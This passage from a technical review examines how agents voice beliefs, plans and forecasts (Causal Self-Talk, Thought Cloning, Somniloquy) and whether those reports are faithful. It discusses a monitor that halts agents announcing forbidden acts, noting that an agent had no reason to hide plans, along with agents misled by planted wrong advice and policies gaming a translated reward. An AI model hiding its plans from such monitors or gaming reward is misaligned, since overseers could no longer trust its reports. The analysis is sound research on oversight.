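An engineer could use this kind of control for diagnosis. Suppose the agent keeps going to the red room for a gavagai that is in the blue room, and its message names the red room. The engineer resets the memory and injects a message that names the blue room. If the agent now goes to the blue room, the fault is probably in how it forms or updates its belief. If it still goes to the red room, the fault is probably in how it turns a belief into movement. Roy and colleagues did not try this on faulty agents.

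Connecting the message to the agent's behaviour also means that a mistaken message can send the agent to the wrong room, whereas a mistake by an ordinary decoder misleads only the people who read it. Chen, Bai and Yuille (2026), in *The Compliance Trap*, studied a similar problem in language models that operate websites. They gave five models notes containing plausible but wrong advice about the task. Depending on the model, the first action followed the advice in 63% to 72% of cases. On the tasks where Qwen3.5-27B followed it, success fell from 49% without the notes to 24% with them. The agents had not written these notes, but an agent that acts on its own mistaken message faces the same risk.

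### What happens when the memory is intact

In normal use, the agent keeps its memory, so the message repeats what the internal state already holds, as it does in a fed-back decoder. The network could learn to use the message when its memory is blank and ignore it otherwise. The injection test would not detect this, because it always begins with a reset. The test shows that the message can guide an agent that has lost its memory, but not that the message guides the agent during an ordinary run.

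Chen and colleagues found something similar in their web agents. When they withheld the wrong advice until the third step, it had only a weak effect. They attribute this to the agent having already committed to a course of action. However, a typical task took only about seven steps, so late advice also had fewer steps left to affect.

One solution is to remove the other source of information permanently. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, did this with language models that write out their reasoning before answering. The model reads the question and writes its reasoning. The program then removes the question, and the model has to answer from the reasoning alone. Training rewards reasoning that makes the correct answer more probable than it was for the untrained model:

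$$R = \ln \pi_\theta(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}) - \ln \pi'(\text{answer} \mid \text{reasoning}'),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, and $\pi'$ and $\text{reasoning}'$ come from the untrained one.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, this training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 57.1%. An otherwise identical model that could still see the question reached 63.3%. Over five datasets, the two models averaged 66.6% and 70.2%, so removing the question lowered average accuracy by only 3.6 points.

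Viteri and colleagues then damaged the written reasoning by deleting or replacing parts of it. On a set of science questions, the model that couldn't see the question lost 25 percentage points more accuracy than the one that could. On arithmetic, it lost 1.5 points less. A larger loss for the model that couldn't see the question is partly a result of the design, since the other model could use the question to recover from damaged reasoning.

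Even here, the reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. Viteri and colleagues acknowledge that a model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write reasoning that fits it. They claim only that the reasoning is enough to produce the answer.

### A message that must contain everything

If the agent's memory is reset to the start of the episode, the message must contain everything the agent needs from its past. This is feasible in DaxDucks because the agent needs only the positions of four tags, and the researchers chose in advance to include them in the message. Roy and colleagues consider it unrealistic in more complex environments.

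Agents often make bad choices about what to write down. Shen and Li (2026), in *Decision-Sufficient State Representations*, tested this in text-based cooking games. One language model, the writer, rewrote a short summary of the game at every step. Another, the reader, chose each action from the latest summary and the current observation. The reader won 97.8% of games when it had the full history, and nearly every game when it had a 128-token summary (roughly a hundred words) that the researchers had filled with the correct facts. With summaries written by a language model, it won at most 17%. The necessary facts would have fit, but the writer left out some that mattered later.

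Training the writer raised the success rate by 7 percentage points when the facts were needed soon, but the benefit shrank as the delay grew. A hand-written rule about which facts to keep worked better at every delay. The DaxDucks agent had a similar advantage because the researchers decided in advance what its message would contain.

Researchers have begun to train coding agents under the same constraint. In *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026), the agent saves a file of at most 8,192 bytes, and the program then deletes the agent's message history. The agent is left with only the original instructions and what it can read back from its files. This paper uses reinforcement learning and *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026) uses distillation, which resemble the reward and distillation variants of Causal Self-Talk. The files are working notes and needn't make sense to a human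 reader.

Roy and colleagues proposed, but did not test, a more general version of Causal Self-Talk that would reset the memory to various earlier steps instead of always to the first. The message could then be partial, because the agent would combine it with what it still remembered. This version would also provide far more training examples, since a 5,000-step episode has about 12.5 million pairs of an earlier and a later step, compared with about 5,000 when every reset goes back to the start.

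### Beliefs with a known answer

DaxDucks runs in a simulator that records where every tag is, and Roy and colleagues used those records to train the messages. A robot in a real building would rarely have such complete records. Roy and colleagues leave open how well the method works with less data, or in situations that the messages' training did not cover.

The text descriptions of activations by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues show that, without such records, descriptions can contain false details even when they have some causal connection to behaviour. The training resembles memory reconstruction in that it rewards a description if a second model can rebuild the original activations from it. While Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme about a rabbit, the researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, and pushed the model's activations in the corresponding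 direction. This changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But a description of the activations for a text about a historical dynasty, for example, might name a king the text never mentioned.

Even with perfect records, the messages in DaxDucks describe the world rather than the agent's goals. "The gavagai is in the blue room" expresses a belief, while the goal of finding a gavagai comes from the instruction. An agent that had learned to seek out blue walls, like the key robot that headed for yellow mats, could produce accurate messages about the gavagai without mentioning the walls.

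Roy and colleagues accept that a full answer to "Why did you do that?" might include the agent's goals and plans, and expect that their method could cover these with the right training data. That data would be harder to get, because the simulator records where each tag is but not what goal the agent has learned to pursue.

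## An agent that learns thoughts together with actions: Thought Cloning

A hand-coded program that solves a task in stages has to track its current subgoal, so it keeps a record of goals, unlike the DaxDucks simulator. In *Thought Cloning* (2023), Hu and Clune used this kind of record to train an agent that states its current subgoal while it acts, for example "open red door to explore".

Thought Cloning uses imitation learning, with no reward. Unlike behavioural cloning, it copies a sentence along with each of the expert's actions. An earlier paper, *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, similarly argued that demonstrations can reveal much more about an expert than a list of inputs and actions.

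### Thoughts from a solver

Hu and Clune describe their method as imitating human thinking, and they hope to apply it to videos of people talking while they play games, but their experiments used no human thoughts. They used the hardest level of the BabyAI grid world, a maze of nine rooms. A mission might be "put a key next to the blue ball and pick up the green key".

BabyAI's built-in solver solves such missions with hand-written rules. Hu and Clune wrote further rules that turn the solver's internal state at each step into a sentence. The sentence gives both the immediate plan and its purpose, because the solver might open a red door either because the mission requires it or only to see what is behind it. They generated one million trajectories this way. To imitate messy real commentary, they gave every step a 1% chance of starting a short stretch of random actions with a random thought.

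Apart from this noise, the sentences accurately describe the solver, because the rules translate the internal state that determines its moves. The agent learns to produce the same sentences, but they may not accurately describe the agent.

### Two generators and their training loss

The agent has two parts. The thought generator reads the mission, the observations so far and its own earlier thoughts, and writes the next thought word by word. The action generator reads the mission, the observations and the current thought, and assigns a probability to each action. The possible actions are turning left or right, moving forward, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door.

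Let $M$ be the mission, $x_{1:t}$ the observations up to step $t$, $z_t$ the solver's thought and $a_t$ its action. Training minimises

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[ -\alpha \log P_{\text{thought}}(z_t \mid M, x_{1:t}, z_{1:t-1}) \;-\; \log P_{\text{action}}(a_t \mid M, x_{1:t}, z_t) \Big].$$

The first term penalises the thought generator for giving a low probability to the solver's sentence. At a probability of 0.5 the penalty is about 0.7 before weighting, and at 0.01 it is about 4.6. The second term penalises the action generator in the same way for giving a low probability to the solver's action. Hu and Clune set $\alpha = 2$, which doubles the first penalty. Their code also includes a small bonus for keeping the action probabilities spread out.

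The action generator in the second term takes a thought as input. This can be the solver's correct thought (called teacher forcing) or the one that the thought generator has just written. In the final version, the share of correct thoughts falls steadily from 100% to 0% during training, and at test time the agent has only its own thoughts.

### Did copying thoughts help?

Hu and Clune tested their agents on new mazes and missions of the kind seen in training. They compared Thought Cloning with several versions of behavioural cloning and with a published result from *Think Before You Act* (2023), which trained one network to switch between writing subgoals and choosing actions.

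| Agent | Parameters (millions) | Training data | Missions completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 20.6 | Actions | 91.2% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 | Actions | 91.9% |
| Behavioural cloning, larger network | 83.9 | Actions, twice as many episodes | 92.7% |
| Thought Cloning network without the thought loss | 82.5 | Actions | 65.5% |
| *Think Before You Act* | about 124 | Actions and language | 85.2% |
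| Thought Cloning | 82.5 | Actions and thoughts | 96.2% |

The network without the thought loss has almost the same structure as Thought Cloning, but its training includes no target thoughts, so it has to learn its thoughts from their effect on the action error. Sampling a single word would block the calculation of that effect, so Hu and Clune passed the raw scores for all words to the action generator instead.

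They consider this the fairest comparison, but the network did 26 points worse than a plain behavioural cloning network with a quarter as many parameters. It was evidently hard to train, so Thought Cloning's 31-point lead over it exaggerates the value of the thoughts. The larger behavioural cloning networks are a better baseline. The best of them failed 7.3% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Thought Cloning.

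Hu and Clune also tried missions harder than any in the training data, measuring difficulty by solution length and mission complexity. Thought Cloning's lead over behavioural cloning grew as the missions got harder. Thought Cloning also adapted better when they trained both agents further on the hard missions, except at one level where both were already nearly perfect. They tested the network without the thought loss only on missions like those in the training data, so the results on harder missions do not separate the effect of the thoughts from that of the network's size and structure.

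Better performance doesn't prove that the agent uses its thoughts when it acts. Learning to predict the thoughts may simply improve the network's internal state. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (Chen, Belkhale and colleagues, 2025) found this in robot models that learn to write reasoning before acting. On a simulated benchmark of 90 tasks, a model that wrote its reasoning succeeded 90.8% of the time. Another model, trained on the same reasoning with some of it randomly left out, succeeded 89.4% of the time while writing nothing. On a more varied set of real robot tasks, writing the reasoning did help.

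Thought Cloning's two generators have separate weights, so this explanation fits it less well than it fits a robot model with a single network. Testing the explanation would still require running the trained agent with its thoughts blanked out.

### The Future Action Declaration Score

Hu and Clune measured how well thoughts and actions agree with what they call the Future Action Declaration Score. It covers every action other than moving and turning:

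$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{non-navigation actions that a thought announced beforehand}}{\text{all non-navigation actions}}$$

Suppose an agent's mission is "open the red door and pick up the green key", and it takes 40 steps. In 36 of them it moves or turns. The other four are:

| Step | Thought beforehand | Action | Announced? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | Open red door to complete open mission | Opens the red door | Yes |
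| 17 | Pick up green key to complete pickup mission | Picks up a blue ball in its way | No |
| 21 | Drop blue ball | Drops the blue ball | Yes |
| 40 | Pick up green key to complete pickup mission | Picks up the green key | Yes |

The score is 3/4. Thought Cloning agents scored close to 1 both on missions like those in training and on the harder ones.

This is a form of correlational faithfulness, but it is measured in the opposite direction from DaxDucks. Roy and colleagues measured how often the agent went to the room its message named, whereas the declaration score measures how often a thought had named the action the agent took. If the agent in the example spent steps 25 to 33 thinking "open grey door to explore" and then walked away from the door, its score would still be 0.75, because the calculation leaves out announced actions that the agent never takes.

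The score also does not cover navigation, which takes up most of an episode. In a sample trajectory from Hu and Clune's training data, the thought for 62 of 213 steps is "explore unseen area", which is compatible with almost any route.

The thought generator and the action generator learned from the same solver and receive the same mission and observations. Nearly every action could therefore match the stated thought even if the action generator did not use the thoughts.

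### Halting the agent when it announces a forbidden act

If thoughts reliably announce actions, a program can read each thought and stop the agent before it does something forbidden. Hu and Clune call this Precrime Intervention. They tested it with three separate bans:

- touching any red item,
- picking up any ball, and
- picking up the object that the mission asks for.

The third case is the hardest test because the agent has learned to do what the ban forbids. The intervention eliminated almost all violations in all three cases. It requires no retraining, so an operator could add a ban after the agent has been trained.

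The result requires thoughts to come before actions, but it would hold even if they didn't cause them. A decoder that predicted the agent's next pickup from its internal state could trigger the halt just as well. Hu and Clune reported how often violations occurred, but not how often the program stopped an agent that would have done nothing wrong. A thought such as "pick up blue ball" might trigger a halt even if the agent was about to change its plan.

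The test was also easy. The thoughts follow fixed patterns, so a forbidden plan looks much the same each time. And the agent had no incentive to hide its plans, because its training never penalised it for stating them.

### The debugging episode

Hu and Clune report that reading the thoughts helped them fix their agent. An early version did well during training but often failed in testing, and its thoughts showed that it was stuck. In one example, the agent formed the wrong thought "pickup blue box to complete putnext mission" at step 53 and kept it until the episode ran out at step 2,880.

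This led them to examine how they had trained the agent. They had used teacher forcing throughout, so the action generator had always received the solver's correct thoughts, and the agent had never practised recovering from a wrong one. At test time it had to rely on its own thoughts, some of which were wrong.

They also tried switching abruptly from correct thoughts to the agent's own. The agent then produced nonsense such as "open blue" and "pickup door door", and training became unstable. Withdrawing the correct thoughts gradually worked. An agent trained this way still had a wrong thought at step 53 of the printed example, but by step 131 it had moved on to "open grey door to explore".

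The paper's two accounts of this episode differ. In the main text, the early agent oscillates between several wrong thoughts and the abrupt switch comes after the diagnosis, whereas in the supplement the agent persists in one wrong thought and the switch comes before the diagnosis. Both kinds of failure may have occurred. The order of events matters little for the repair, but more for judging how directly the thoughts led to the diagnosis.

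Someone watching only the movements of an agent that wanders for 2,800 steps might suspect its vision, its memory or its ability to find a route. The repeated sentence about the blue box suggests that the problem is instead its choice of subgoal. Hu and Clune say the problem would have been much harder to find from the actions alone.

However, the episode is weak evidence that self-reports make faults easier to diagnose. It is a single case, reported by the people who built the agent and were promoting the method. Nobody tried to find the same fault without the thoughts, which is the comparison that controlled studies of repair make. Hu and Clune also had another clue, because an agent that succeeds when given correct thoughts and fails without them points to teacher forcing, even if nobody reads the thoughts. They say that the gradual schedule "dramatically improved performance", but they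 give no success rate for the earlier versions.

In this case, the thoughts helped the developers diagnose a problem that adding thoughts had created. A behavioural cloning agent has no thought generator, so it can't get stuck on a wrong sentence. The declaration score would not have revealed the problem, since an agent loses no points if it announces for thousands of steps that it will pick up a box and never does.

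### Do the thoughts cause the actions?

The best evidence that the agent's thoughts affect its actions comes from replacing them with the solver's correct ones. The agent then performed almost perfectly even on the hardest missions, where its own thoughts often led to failure. It completed a median of 99.2% of the tasks described in the solver's thoughts on missions similar to the training data, and 96.0% on those furthest from it. The action generator and the missions were unchanged, so the improvement must have come from the new thoughts.

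Hu and Clune take this to mean that the agent's weakness is in planning, and that people could steer it by supplying thoughts. But a correct thought rarely conflicts with the mission. Suppose the mission is "pick up the green key" and the key is in view. Given the thought "pick up green key", an agent that follows its thoughts would pick up the key, and so would an agent that ignores them whenever it can see its target. Given the thought "pick up red ball", only the second agent would still pick up the key. Roy and colleagues used false messages in their injected-message test for this reason, whereas Hu and Clune report results only for correct thoughts.

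The action generator could choose actions without using the thought, because it receives the mission and all the observations. Early in training, however, using the solver's sentence reduces its error, because the sentence states the current plan, which the generator would otherwise have to work out from a long series of partial views. The fed-back decoder in DaxDucks lacked this advantage because its message contained nothing new.

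That incentive weakens as the correct thoughts disappear. When the agent's own thought is wrong, the training data still contain the solver's action, which fits the solver's thought. The action generator then predicts that action best by ignoring the agent's thought and using the mission and the observations. The change that fixed the debugging problem may therefore have taught the agent to ignore some of its thoughts. Hu and Clune did not compare how closely the agent followed its thoughts before and after the change.

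Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes (2026) report in *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* that Thought Cloning's performance fell by almost 40% when they removed the mission. This could be because the action generator relies heavily on the mission and little on the thought, or because the thoughts themselves got worse, since the thought generator also needs the mission to plan. Removing the mission from the action generator alone would help distinguish between these explanations.

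Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, tested false reasoning on later driving models with a structure similar to Thought Cloning's. These models write their reasoning, then choose an action based on it and the camera image. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an incorrect version and left the image unchanged, the models' score on navigation decisions fell from 72 to 12 out of 100. A policy with access to the camera image may therefore still depend heavily on its written reasoning. The result shows that such models don't always bypass that reasoning, but it doesn't settle whether Thought Cloning does, because these models are much larger than Hu and Clune's and learned from different data.

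### From solver thoughts to human ones

Hu and Clune expected the method to do best with large amounts of real commentary. They acknowledged that an agent could also learn bad habits from people's words, including "false yet persuasive rationalizations".

ByteDance has since trained a game-playing agent on a large collection of such commentary. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Game-TARS*, recorded players' screens, keyboard and mouse input, and voices across about 500 games, and asked the players to say what they were thinking at least three times a minute. Software transcribed the speech, and a language model cleaned up the transcripts.

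The recordings had two problems that a solver's thoughts don't have. Many remarks were too abstract to determine what the player did next. Some players also stopped playing while they talked, so much of the commentary accompanied no action.

Wang and colleagues dealt with this by filtering thoughts. They found the steps where their model failed to predict the player's action without a thought. At those steps the model wrote a thought and predicted the action again, and they kept the thought only if the new prediction was right. This favours thoughts that change the action, an effect that Hu and Clune's training does not ensure. However, the thoughts are the model's rather than the player's, and a language model rewrote them after the filtering, so their final wording was not tested.

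Thinking more often did not always improve the agent's performance. In the game Minecraft, the agent succeeded on 55% of tasks without thoughts, 45% with a thought at every step and 63% when it thought only at selected steps. In the shooting game Doom, it did best without thoughts. One main cause of the worse results was that the agent wrongly concluded it had already reached a goal and stopped too soon. These wrong thoughts affected its actions, much as the thought about the blue box did in Hu and Clune's early agent.

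Other researchers generate thoughts instead of recording them. *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* (2025) started from recordings of people using a computer and had a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, write a thought to explain each action. Like the Frogger explanations, these thoughts were written to fit actions already taken, and the person may have had a different reason.

Trivedi and colleagues also had a model describe recorded behaviour and trained a second network to generate similar descriptions from the agent's recent history. Their agent acts on its current description and replaces it at regular intervals. A designer can supply the first description to steer the agent towards one style of behaviour, and doesn't need a recorded thought for every step.

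People's speech while learning a game is quite unlike the solver's sentences. In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded 64 people thinking aloud in games whose rules and goals they had to discover, and collected 144 successful runs. Sometimes a player marked an insight only with an exclamation, and the researchers had to infer from later moves what the player had understood. In half of the runs, players described a rule only roughly, for instance noticing that an enemy followed them but not how far behind.

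The players also corrected 11 of the 15 wrong conclusions about the rules that Liu and colleagues identified. One player thought an object was a teleport pipe like those in the Mario games, tried it and dropped the idea. Hu and Clune's solver never supplied an example of testing and dropping a wrong idea. Its only wrong thoughts were random ones that the researchers had inserted, and their early agent failed because it had never practised recovering from a mistake.

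## Translating a world model's predictions into sentences: Somniloquy

A Thought Cloning agent can say that it will open a red door, but it doesn't say what it expects to happen next. In *Translating Latent State World Model Representations into Natural Language*, Barker and Leonetti (2026) present Somniloquy, an algorithm meant to put such expectations into words by describing the future states that an agent's world model predicts. In their example, a household robot says it will wipe the table. A listener would also want to know whether the robot expects to find objects there, and what will happen to them.

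### How a Dreamer agent predicts the future

A world model is an agent's learned simulator of how its environment responds to actions. Somniloquy builds on Dreamer, a reinforcement learning algorithm. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues tested Dreamer's third version on more than 150 tasks, including finding diamonds in Minecraft without human demonstrations (*Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, 2025).

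Dreamer can compute its next internal state in two ways. While the agent is acting, it uses the current internal state $m_t$, the action $a_t$ and the new observation $x_{t+1}$. To predict, it has to manage without the observation:

$$m_{t+1} \sim q(m_{t+1} \mid m_t, a_t, x_{t+1}), \qquad \hat m_{t+1} \sim p(\hat m_{t+1} \mid \hat m_t, a_t).$$

The training program replays stored experience and adjusts the network so that each internal state contains enough information to reconstruct the observation and predict the reward. It also adjusts the network to bring the state predicted without the observation closer to the one computed with it.

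The program can then start from a real situation, let the policy choose an action, predict the next state, and repeat these two steps. Researchers call this chain of states and actions a rollout. Dreamer trains its policy on rollouts of 16 steps, so the agent can practise without acting. Training makes actions more probable if they lead to high predicted reward. Another network, the critic, estimates the reward after the last step. The second version of Dreamer, described in *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020), ran 2,500 rollouts in parallel on one graphics chip.

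### Training the translator

Somniloquy adds a translator that reads a sequence of internal states and writes a description word by word. The translator is a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, with an encoder and a decoder as in machine translation.

Training the translator requires examples of internal states paired with correct descriptions. For each environment, Barker and Leonetti wrote a program called a narrator, which applies fixed rules to the simulator's records and prints what the agent did over a stretch of experience. The translator doesn't need the narrator after training. Barker and Leonetti note that people or a vision-language model could supply the descriptions instead.

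The translator can use only the words that the narrator can print. If the narrator has no rule for spilled wine, no translation will mention a spill, even if the world model predicts one. The translator also learns from internal states computed with real observations, but it must read predicted states to translate a forecast. It will work well only if the two kinds of state are similar.

Barker and Leonetti had to decide whether learning to translate should change the world model. In their default version it does, because the program minimises a combined loss:

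$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{world}} + 10\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{trans}}.$$

The second term penalises wrong words, and the factor of 10 makes it roughly as large as the loss for reconstructing observations. The program can reduce this penalty by improving the translator or by making the internal states easier to translate. In the alternative version, the translation loss adjusts only the translator.

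The two versions translated about equally well. In one test environment, a simulated kitchen, the agent seemed to earn more reward, and more consistently, when the translation loss could reshape the world model. In the other, a survival game, this made no significant difference.

The alternative version has an advantage for diagnosis. The policy reads the same internal states as the translator, so when the default version reshapes those states, it can change the agent's behaviour. An engineer who retrained a faulty agent with the default version might then be studying an agent with different faults.

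### Checking forecasts against what happened

To test a translation, Barker and Leonetti produced a 16-step plan inside the world model and translated it. They then carried out the plan in the simulator, had the narrator describe the result, and compared the two texts. They repeated this through 15 episodes at each evaluation and averaged the results over five training runs.

Barker and Leonetti used two environments without randomness. Crafter is a two-dimensional game, similar to Minecraft, in which the agent gathers resources and makes tools. AI2-THOR is a realistic home simulator, where the agent had to pick up as many different objects in a kitchen as it could. In Crafter, the translations matched the narrator's descriptions closely throughout training. In AI2-THOR, the translations also did well, but the scores varied more and were lower during training. Crafter normally generates a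 new world for each episode, but they kept the same world throughout each training run, so the agent was making forecasts about a place it had visited many times.

The score was BLEU-4, a standard measure in machine translation. It calculates what proportion of the runs of one, two, three and four consecutive words in one text also appear in the other, and combines the four proportions into a number between 0 and 1. A high score can hide a serious mistake. Suppose the translation is "the agent walks to the counter and picks up the knife", but the agent really picks up the apple. If the narrator's sentence is otherwise identical, the score is

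$$\left(\tfrac{10}{11} \times \tfrac{9}{10} \times \tfrac{8}{9} \times \tfrac{7}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.89.$$

Wu, Tian and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem in *From Foresight to Forethought*, using a similar translator for a robot arm. They compared descriptions of three outcomes: grasping a cup by the handle, grasping it by the rim, and failing to grasp it. Two common similarity measures, one of them based on shared words, could not cleanly separate descriptions of the same outcome from descriptions of different ones, so Wu and colleagues had a language model score the similarity. They also checked by hand whether each description was right.

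Comparing single descriptions doesn't work when the environment is random, because even a perfect forecast will sometimes differ from what happens. For this case, Barker and Leonetti built a grid with teleporters that send the agent to one of several squares at random. They translated 30 rollouts from each starting state and compared how often each destination appeared with its true probability. Their measure was the total variation distance,

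$$\text{TVD} = \tfrac{1}{2} \sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|,$$

where $p_i$ is the true probability of destination $i$ and $\hat p_i$ is its share of the translations. Suppose a teleporter sends the agent north or east with equal probability, and 18 of the 30 translations say north. The shares are 0.6 and 0.4, so the distance is $\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1$.

A distance of 0.1 could easily be due to chance. Even with a perfect world model and a perfect translator, 30 samples would give an average distance of 0.07, and a distance of 0.1 or more about 36% of the time. Barker and Leonetti conclude that the translations captured the true odds "somewhat accurately".

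The test does not check whether each sentence matches its own rollout. A translator that ignored the internal states and wrote "north" at random half the time would do just as well in this example.

### Is the world model wrong, or the translator?

If the agent forecasts that it will pick up a knife and then picks up an apple, the world model may have predicted a knife, or it may have predicted an apple that the translator described as a knife. Barker and Leonetti's test cannot distinguish these cases, which they name as one of the main limitations of their work. An engineer would need to know which component was at fault, because a faulty world model can also damage the policy trained inside it, while a faulty translator can mislead readers even when the agent works perfectly.

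One way to separate them would be to train a second decoder that turns each predicted state into physical facts, such as the position of every object. The narrator could then describe those facts by the same rules it applies to the real run. In the example, the three descriptions would identify the fault as follows:

| Translator's description of the prediction | Narrator's description of the decoded prediction | Narrator's description of the real run | Fault |
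|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | Apple | Apple | Translator |
| Knife | Knife | Apple | World model |
| Apple | Knife | Apple | Both, but the errors cancel out |

The last case would get a perfect score on Barker and Leonetti's test. The method relies on the second decoder being accurate. The engineer could check that first, using states computed from real observations.

Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Dreams*, used a decoder of this kind to study Dreamer's type of world model on four simulated movement tasks. They had the model predict 50 steps ahead, decoded the simulated body's positions from the predictions, and compared them with the results of running the same actions in the simulator. The predictions stayed accurate or improved when the model received observations along the way, but errors built up when it didn't.

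Berger and colleagues also trained five extra predictors and used their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. When a rollout started from an unfamiliar state, uncertainty was high at first but soon fell to normal levels, even as the error grew. They found evidence that rollouts drift towards states that were common in training, whether or not the real body would go there. Given such a rollout, a translator would probably produce an ordinary, fluent sentence, because the predicted states look familiar. Somniloquy's plans are about a third as long as these rollouts, so errors have less time to build up.

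Wu and colleagues also separated prediction errors from translation errors by comparing descriptions of predicted states with descriptions of states computed from camera images of what really happened. The descriptions were right 82% of the time with predicted states and 85% with real ones. By this comparison, prediction added three percentage points of error, and most mistakes remained even when the translator worked from the real states.

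However, Wu and colleagues found that the world model was 78% accurate on average, and they blame it for most of the system's failures. On the cup task, the descriptions were right 90% of the time and the world model 80%. This may be because they trained the translator to describe the real outcome from the predicted states, so it could learn to correct the world model's regular mistakes. Its descriptions would then forecast outcomes more accurately but reflect the world model's predictions less faithfully.

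Rebuilding the internal states from the sentence alone, as in Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders*, would test the translation without a record of the real outcome. A poor reconstruction would suggest that the translation had lost information, but it would not show that the sentence was false. Even an accurate short sentence about 16 steps would leave out a great deal.

### The forecast is not the plan behind the action

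Barker and Leonetti describe Somniloquy as letting an agent state its plan before acting. But in a standard Dreamer agent, the policy, called the actor, does not consult a rollout before it acts. Hafner and colleagues select each action "by sampling from the actor network without lookahead". An earlier version of their paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), uses the more explicit phrase "without lookahead planning".

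*Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls Dreamer's approach background planning because the agent uses rollouts to train its policy. Dreamer's predecessor, PlaNet, used its world model to plan while acting.

The rollout behind a Somniloquy sentence is an extra computation, and the sentence, like any ordinary decoder's output, does not affect what the agent does. The sentence can still forecast the agent's behaviour well, because the policy that controls the agent also chooses the actions in the rollout.

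Barker and Leonetti had the agent carry out the plan that the translator had described, so the test did not measure how well such sentences forecast an agent acting freely. A standard Dreamer agent chooses each action based on its latest observation, so it may depart from the predicted path as soon as something unexpected happens. It also samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, so two runs from the same state can differ even in an environment without randomness.

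A forecast is enough to let someone stop the agent, as with Hu and Clune's Precrime Intervention. For example, a person could stop a robot before it carries red wine across a new carpet. A designer could also make the agent commit to a plan after a person approves its description. The plan would then cause the agent's actions, while the sentence would still only describe the plan.

A correct forecast also doesn't explain the behaviour. Barker and Leonetti acknowledge that their translations cover what the agent will do and not why.

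### Descriptions that choose the action

In Wu and colleagues' robot system, by contrast, the descriptions help determine what the robot does. A policy trained on human demonstrations proposes 100 possible movements, which a program groups into six. A Dreamer world model predicts the result of each, and a language model with 11 billion parameters describes that result, for example as grasping the cup by the handle. The same language model then reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction and picks one. If two descriptions were swapped, the robot could make the wrong movement.

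Wu and colleagues tested this with a cup, a bag of chips and a fork, running 20 trials for each result. They also changed the instructions, for example by adding in the cup task that the handle was covered with oil, so the robot had to grasp the rim.

| How the robot chose a movement | Familiar instructions (cup, bag, fork) | New instructions (cup, bag, fork) |
|---|---|---|
| Original policy, no selection | 30%, 20%, 10% | 50%, 40%, 30% |
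| Language model choosing directly from predicted states | 80%, 40%, 50% | 30%, 40%, 30% |
| Language model choosing from descriptions | 80%, 70%, 70% | 80%, 70%, 60% |

The descriptions helped most when the instructions changed. The language model already had enough information about oily handles to choose well once it was given a description of what each movement would do. If the robot grasps the oily handle, an engineer can use the six descriptions to tell whether the language model misjudged an accurate description or relied on a false one, but not why the original policy proposed those movements.

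### Using translations as a reward

Barker and Leonetti also used the translator to train new policies. A designer writes a goal, such as going to the red key, and the program rewards a rollout when its translation says that the agent has done so:

$$R(\hat m_t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the translation up to step } t \text{ is the first to contain the goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

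Barker and Leonetti tested this in a BabyAI grid with a fixed layout. An agent first took 50,000 random steps without reward, and the world model and translator learned from that experience. They then froze both and trained a separate policy for each of four goals, entirely inside the world model, in 31-step rollouts. At regular intervals, they tested the policies in the real grid over 10 episodes.

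| Goal | Success in the real grid after 100 policy updates |
|---|---|
| Go to the red key | 100% |
| Go to the blue ball | 100% |
| Go to the green ball | 100% |
| Go to the purple box | 100% |

Two other ways of assigning reward also reached 100% on every goal. One used a reward predictor trained on records of when the agent had actually reached the object. The other translated the whole rollout and rewarded only its last state, which slowed learning inside the world model because it gave credit to steps taken after the agent had reached the goal. Since the final scores were equal, the task was probably too easy to show whether a translated reward is as good as a true one.

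In a harder task, a policy trained this way could learn to produce the right sentence without achieving the goal. If the translator sometimes mistook an orange key for a red one, going to the orange key could earn the full reward, and training would make that behaviour more common. The policy could also exploit errors in the world model, for example by walking through a wall that the model fails to predict. Berger and colleagues found that rollouts without observations systematically overestimated reward, which shows that such errors can favour the policy. Standard Dreamer agents keep collecting real experience as they learn, which can correct the world model, but Barker and Leonetti's model was frozen and could not be corrected this way.

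In the BabyAI test, the narrator described only which objects the agent went to and whether it moved. A household robot trained on similar descriptions would lose no reward for knocking over a vase on the way to the key, because the descriptions would not mention the vase.

Using translations to reward the policy also makes them less useful for diagnosis. If the policy has learned to reach states that the translator describes as success, the translations will indicate success whether or not the agent reaches the goal. Trials in the real environment, like those Barker and Leonetti ran, would show whether it does. A second translator, trained separately and kept out of the reward, might also reveal failures if it didn't make the same mistakes as the first.

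## A language model in a grid world: what it knows, says and does

When a Somniloquy forecast is wrong, either the world model or the translator may be at fault. Similarly, when an agent run by a language model walks into a wall, it may have misread the map, favoured the wrong outcome, or had the right information and failed to act on it. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these faults in gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it answers.

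### The grid and the measurements

The agent must walk to a key, which it picks up automatically, and then pass through a locked door to reach a goal. At each step the model receives the whole nine-by-nine grid as text and a line stating whether it has the key. It has no record of earlier moves and doesn't need one. It writes its reasoning, then chooses left, right, up or down. The researchers recorded 200 runs containing 3,194 decisions. They used a single layout with 142 possible states, so they could work out the best move in every case.

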